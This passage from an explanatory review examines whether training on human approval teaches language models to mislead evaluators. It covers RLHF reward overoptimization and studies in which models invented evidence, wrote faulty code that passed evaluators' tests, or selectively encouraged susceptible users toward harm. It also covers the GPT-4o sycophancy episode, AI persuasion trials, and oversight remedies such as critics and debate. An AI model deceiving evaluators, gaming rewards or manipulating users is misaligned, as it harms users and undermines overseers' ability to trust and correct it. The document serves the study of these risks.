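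The defences did have some effect. More search lowered the adversary's win rate, and the separately trained adversary in the table, which won 81% of its games at 512 search steps, almost always lost at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, and in their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Defending against a large enough collection of attacks might therefore make KataGo secure, or at least make beating it require too much computation to be practical. Researchers could test whether capability helps by measuring how much computation a successful attack needs as programs grow stronger, with the amount of search held constant.

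## Whether AI could find inputs that mislead human evaluators

AI developers routinely train language models on large numbers of human ratings, so the models get far more practice at winning people's approval than any swindler does. If raters make predictable mistakes, training could produce answers that exploit them without anyone intending it.

### How training on human approval works

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human evaluators compare pairs of answers from a language model and choose the better one. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer y to a question x a score r(x, y), and usually assumes that people will prefer y to another answer y′ with probability

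1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y))).

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another therefore wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 0.2 higher wins 55%.

Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that it writes answers with higher scores. The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those people have rated, so the developer also penalises drift from the original model. In the formulation that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse, training maximises

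average r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the trained model, π₀ the original one and λ the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the answers that the trained model writes. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r(x, y)/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a black-box search for answers that evaluators approve. The search has no access to their brains or their reasons, so a correct answer can earn the same score as one whose error they overlook. The reward model guides the search by predicting their approval, much as a network fitted to people's choices guided the search in the games of Dezfouli and colleagues.

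### A small error under strong selection

Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 60% of the time (score 1), gives an obviously wrong answer 39% of the time (score 0), and gives a wrong answer with convincing invented evidence 1% of the time (score 1.2). Evaluators thus make a small mistake, preferring the answer with invented evidence to the correct one in 55% of comparisons. The formula gives the following results as the penalty weakens.

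| Penalty λ | Correct | Obviously wrong | Wrong with invented evidence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 79% | 19% | 2% | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 95% | 0.4% | 4% | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 52% | 0% | 48% | 1.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.3% | 0% | 99.7% | 1.20 |

Training first removes the obvious errors, then replaces correct answers with deceptive ones. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would think the model was steadily improving.

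Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a similar rise and fall. They used a large reward model in place of human evaluators, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The large model's score, which counted as the truth, rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, it followed

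R(d) = d · (α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline was weaker. The drift penalty only had the effect of stopping early, without improving the true score at a given distance.

The decline requires errors that favour particular unusual answers. Random errors alone would not cause it. If the score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of any apparent gain would be real, however extensive the search. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the 2022 study as its closest precedent, and notes that later work found the same pattern in methods without a separate reward model. But the 2022 experiment used a model in place of people, so it measured the faults of reward models, not those of human evaluators.

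### An argument in four premises

The claim that training on approval will find inputs that mislead evaluators rests on four premises:

1. Evaluators make errors that an answer can exploit.
2. The search can find answers that exploit them.
3. Training rewards those answers.
4. Nothing else in the process corrects the result.

People's susceptibility to framing and false authority supports the first premise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators' inconsistency pushed results in particular directions in two collections of ratings, whereas mostly random errors would tend to cancel out over many ratings. Removing the least consistent evaluators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The verdict therefore depends heavily on who gives it, but this result doesn't show which group was right.

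The second premise faces the same difficulty as attacks on human vision, because the search usually runs against a reward model, and an answer that exploits the reward model may not fool people. For example, Gao and colleagues saw training produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones, which is a fault anyone can notice.

### Wrong answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this kind of transfer. One language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. A second model wrote programs, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each one, which they could run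 on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What training rewarded | Approved before training | Approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Approval predicted from ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
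| Reading | Approval predicted from general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. With the first reward, evaluators' overall error rate on the reading questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so reduced effort does not explain the increase. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, and its faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator thought of.

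The programming result is less surprising than the reading result, because the researchers designed the programming reward to imitate evaluators' brief checks. The reading rewards came from real human ratings, and the people who provided the ratings for the first one had no time limit. The study is good evidence for the second premise, but its models were small and are now outdated, and the researchers did not vary the evaluators' skill or time.

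### Finding the users who can be manipulated

Developers can also train models on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give during conversations. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of training with simulated users. In one setting, a user described a temptation, such as drug use, to a chatbot that acted as a therapist. Even when only 2% of users approved of being encouraged to give in, the model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

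This selectivity follows from the reward, because the model would have lost the approval of the other 98% of users if it had encouraged everyone. The selectivity also makes the behaviour hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

The researchers built the weakness into their simulated users. A language model played each user and gave the ratings, and the susceptible users' descriptions usually included hints that they were gullible. The effect persisted when the researchers removed these hints, but the experiment still assumes the first premise in order to support the third. Paid evaluators should also be harder to exploit individually, because a model usually has no information about who will rate its answer and can learn only what works on evaluators on average.

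### Flattery in deployed systems

A model is sycophantic when it agrees with a user's stated or implied view even though that view is wrong. Research reviewed by Shapira and colleagues finds that sycophancy often increases after training on human preferences. They prove that training increases it exactly when agreement is positively correlated with exp(r/λ) among the original model's answers, where r is the reward and a larger λ means weaker training. Under weak training, this means that agreeing with a false belief must earn a higher average reward than correcting it. A model that almost never agreed with the belief before training will barely change, because it produces few agreeing answers for training to reinforce. In their own experiments, the reward often favored agreement over correction.

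A practical example came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Its training included a new reward based on users' ratings, and the company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Small trials with users went well. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

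This episode counts partly against the fourth premise, because people noticed the problem and the company reversed the change within days. But the checks before release failed, and the company overruled the experts whose judgement came closest to catching the problem. The model's flattery was also easier to notice than the faults in the programs from Wen and colleagues' study, which might pass a developer's inspection too.

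Other evidence suggests that milder forms of the problem remain. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with an AI assistant for signs that it might undermine users' control over their own beliefs, values or actions. Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this more positively than average, though they were rating whole conversations and may have liked something else about them. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80% but also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

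### What persuasion trials add

Trials of persuasion test more directly how much AI can change people's views. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a greater effect than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the person, and both made the models' claims less accurate. Other researchers have found larger effects from tailoring, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the evidence as conflicting.

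*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent AI models with skilled debaters. British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a debater or a model, and rated it again. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000.

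| Human persuaders | Shift in ratings compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by about 7 pence.

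AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to a similar length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. This is a problem for Mercier's view that people are vigilant about what they hear, at least when a stranger cites many facts they can't check.

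These effects are still far weaker than those of adversarial examples, which can change nearly all of an undefended network's answers to ones the attacker chose. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that about one person in eight moved from one end of the scale to the other and nobody else moved. After talking to AI, 48% of the people who initially opposed the policy supported it, so most did not. The debaters had also picked policies they expected to argue well. Changing one's mind after hearing good arguments isn't a mistake, so the shifts overstate how many people AI misled.

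However, a trick can succeed in training without working on everyone. In the worked example, responses with invented evidence won only 55% of comparisons, but strong selection still made them almost universal. A weakness can therefore shape a model's behaviour even if it is too slight for an attacker to rely on with a single person.

### Mistaken ratings, false beliefs and changed values

When a student approves a faulty program, the harm comes from what the model learns from the mistaken rating. The student may forget the program within minutes. Someone who accepts an invented statistic about immigration has a false belief that may affect later decisions, but better information can correct it. A change in what a person cares about is harder to correct, because the person may no longer want to change back.

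In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, a 2018 post, Wei Dai worries that an AI system could corrupt people's values by accident, even while trying to do what they want. Machine-learning systems fail on adversarial examples and on inputs unlike their training data, and he sees no reason to expect human values to be different. An AI system could, for example, present people with choices or arguments that human judgement has never had to deal with.

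One difficulty with this argument from analogy is deciding what counts as an error. The test for whether an input has exploited someone's judgment is what they would decide if well informed and free of pressure. But a person whose values have changed may endorse the change even under those conditions, as people do after ordinary moral growth. Judging by their earlier values would count all such growth as corruption. Reflection is the natural safeguard, but it can fail, because people can also reason their way to atrocities that their instincts would have rejected.

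The persuasion trials offer some reassurance about single conversations. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. But attitudes to a policy differ from basic values, and the trials did not test the effect of talking to the same system every day for years.

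### Remedies and their evidence

Wen and colleagues did not test longer time limits for evaluators, which seem the simplest remedy. However, the first reward they used for the reading task came from ratings made without a time limit, and optimising against it still produced misleading answers. Shorter answers might also help, since AI lost its advantage in persuasion in one trial when it had to write like a person. That trial did not measure whether people judged the shorter messages more accurately.

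Checking answers against known facts has better support. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for being correct, accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. Such checks work only where someone knows the answer or can test it, and they can miss bad reasoning. *ContextRL* (2026) found that 8.9% of the answers a model produced during training reached the right result through faulty reasoning. Checking only the result would have rewarded those answers.

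Adding evaluators helps against occasional errors but can make the group's judgment worse when most people share the error. Suppose five people judge each wrong answer independently and the majority decides. If each approves it 41% of the time, as in the first reading experiment before training, the majority approves it 33% of the time. If each approves it 65% of the time, as after training, the majority approves it 76% of the time. Evaluators with different skills or information would help more than additional evaluators of the same kind.

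A second AI model can act as a critic, pointing out errors that the evaluator might miss. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2024 that such critics caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, though the critics also flagged bugs that did not exist. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have seldom tested this kind of help on errors that are subtle and misleading. Williams and colleagues similarly used a model during training to discard conversations in which a chatbot behaved harmfully. This often reduced the harm, but in one setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking at all.

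In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each model has a reason to expose any trick the other uses. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, people who could not read the passage answered reading questions correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The debaters could support their claims with verified quotations from the passage, which is not possible in many real disputes.

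Debate also depends on the honest side being able to find the flaw. In 2020, Beth Barnes described a case where it cannot, because a dishonest debater presents a long argument that contains an error somewhere and neither debater can say where. If the argument has 50 steps, only one of them faulty, and the judge has time to check five at random, the chance of finding the error is 10%. The honest debater can insist that there must be a mistake, but a dishonest one could say the same about a long argument that is correct, and the judge could not tell the two situations apart.
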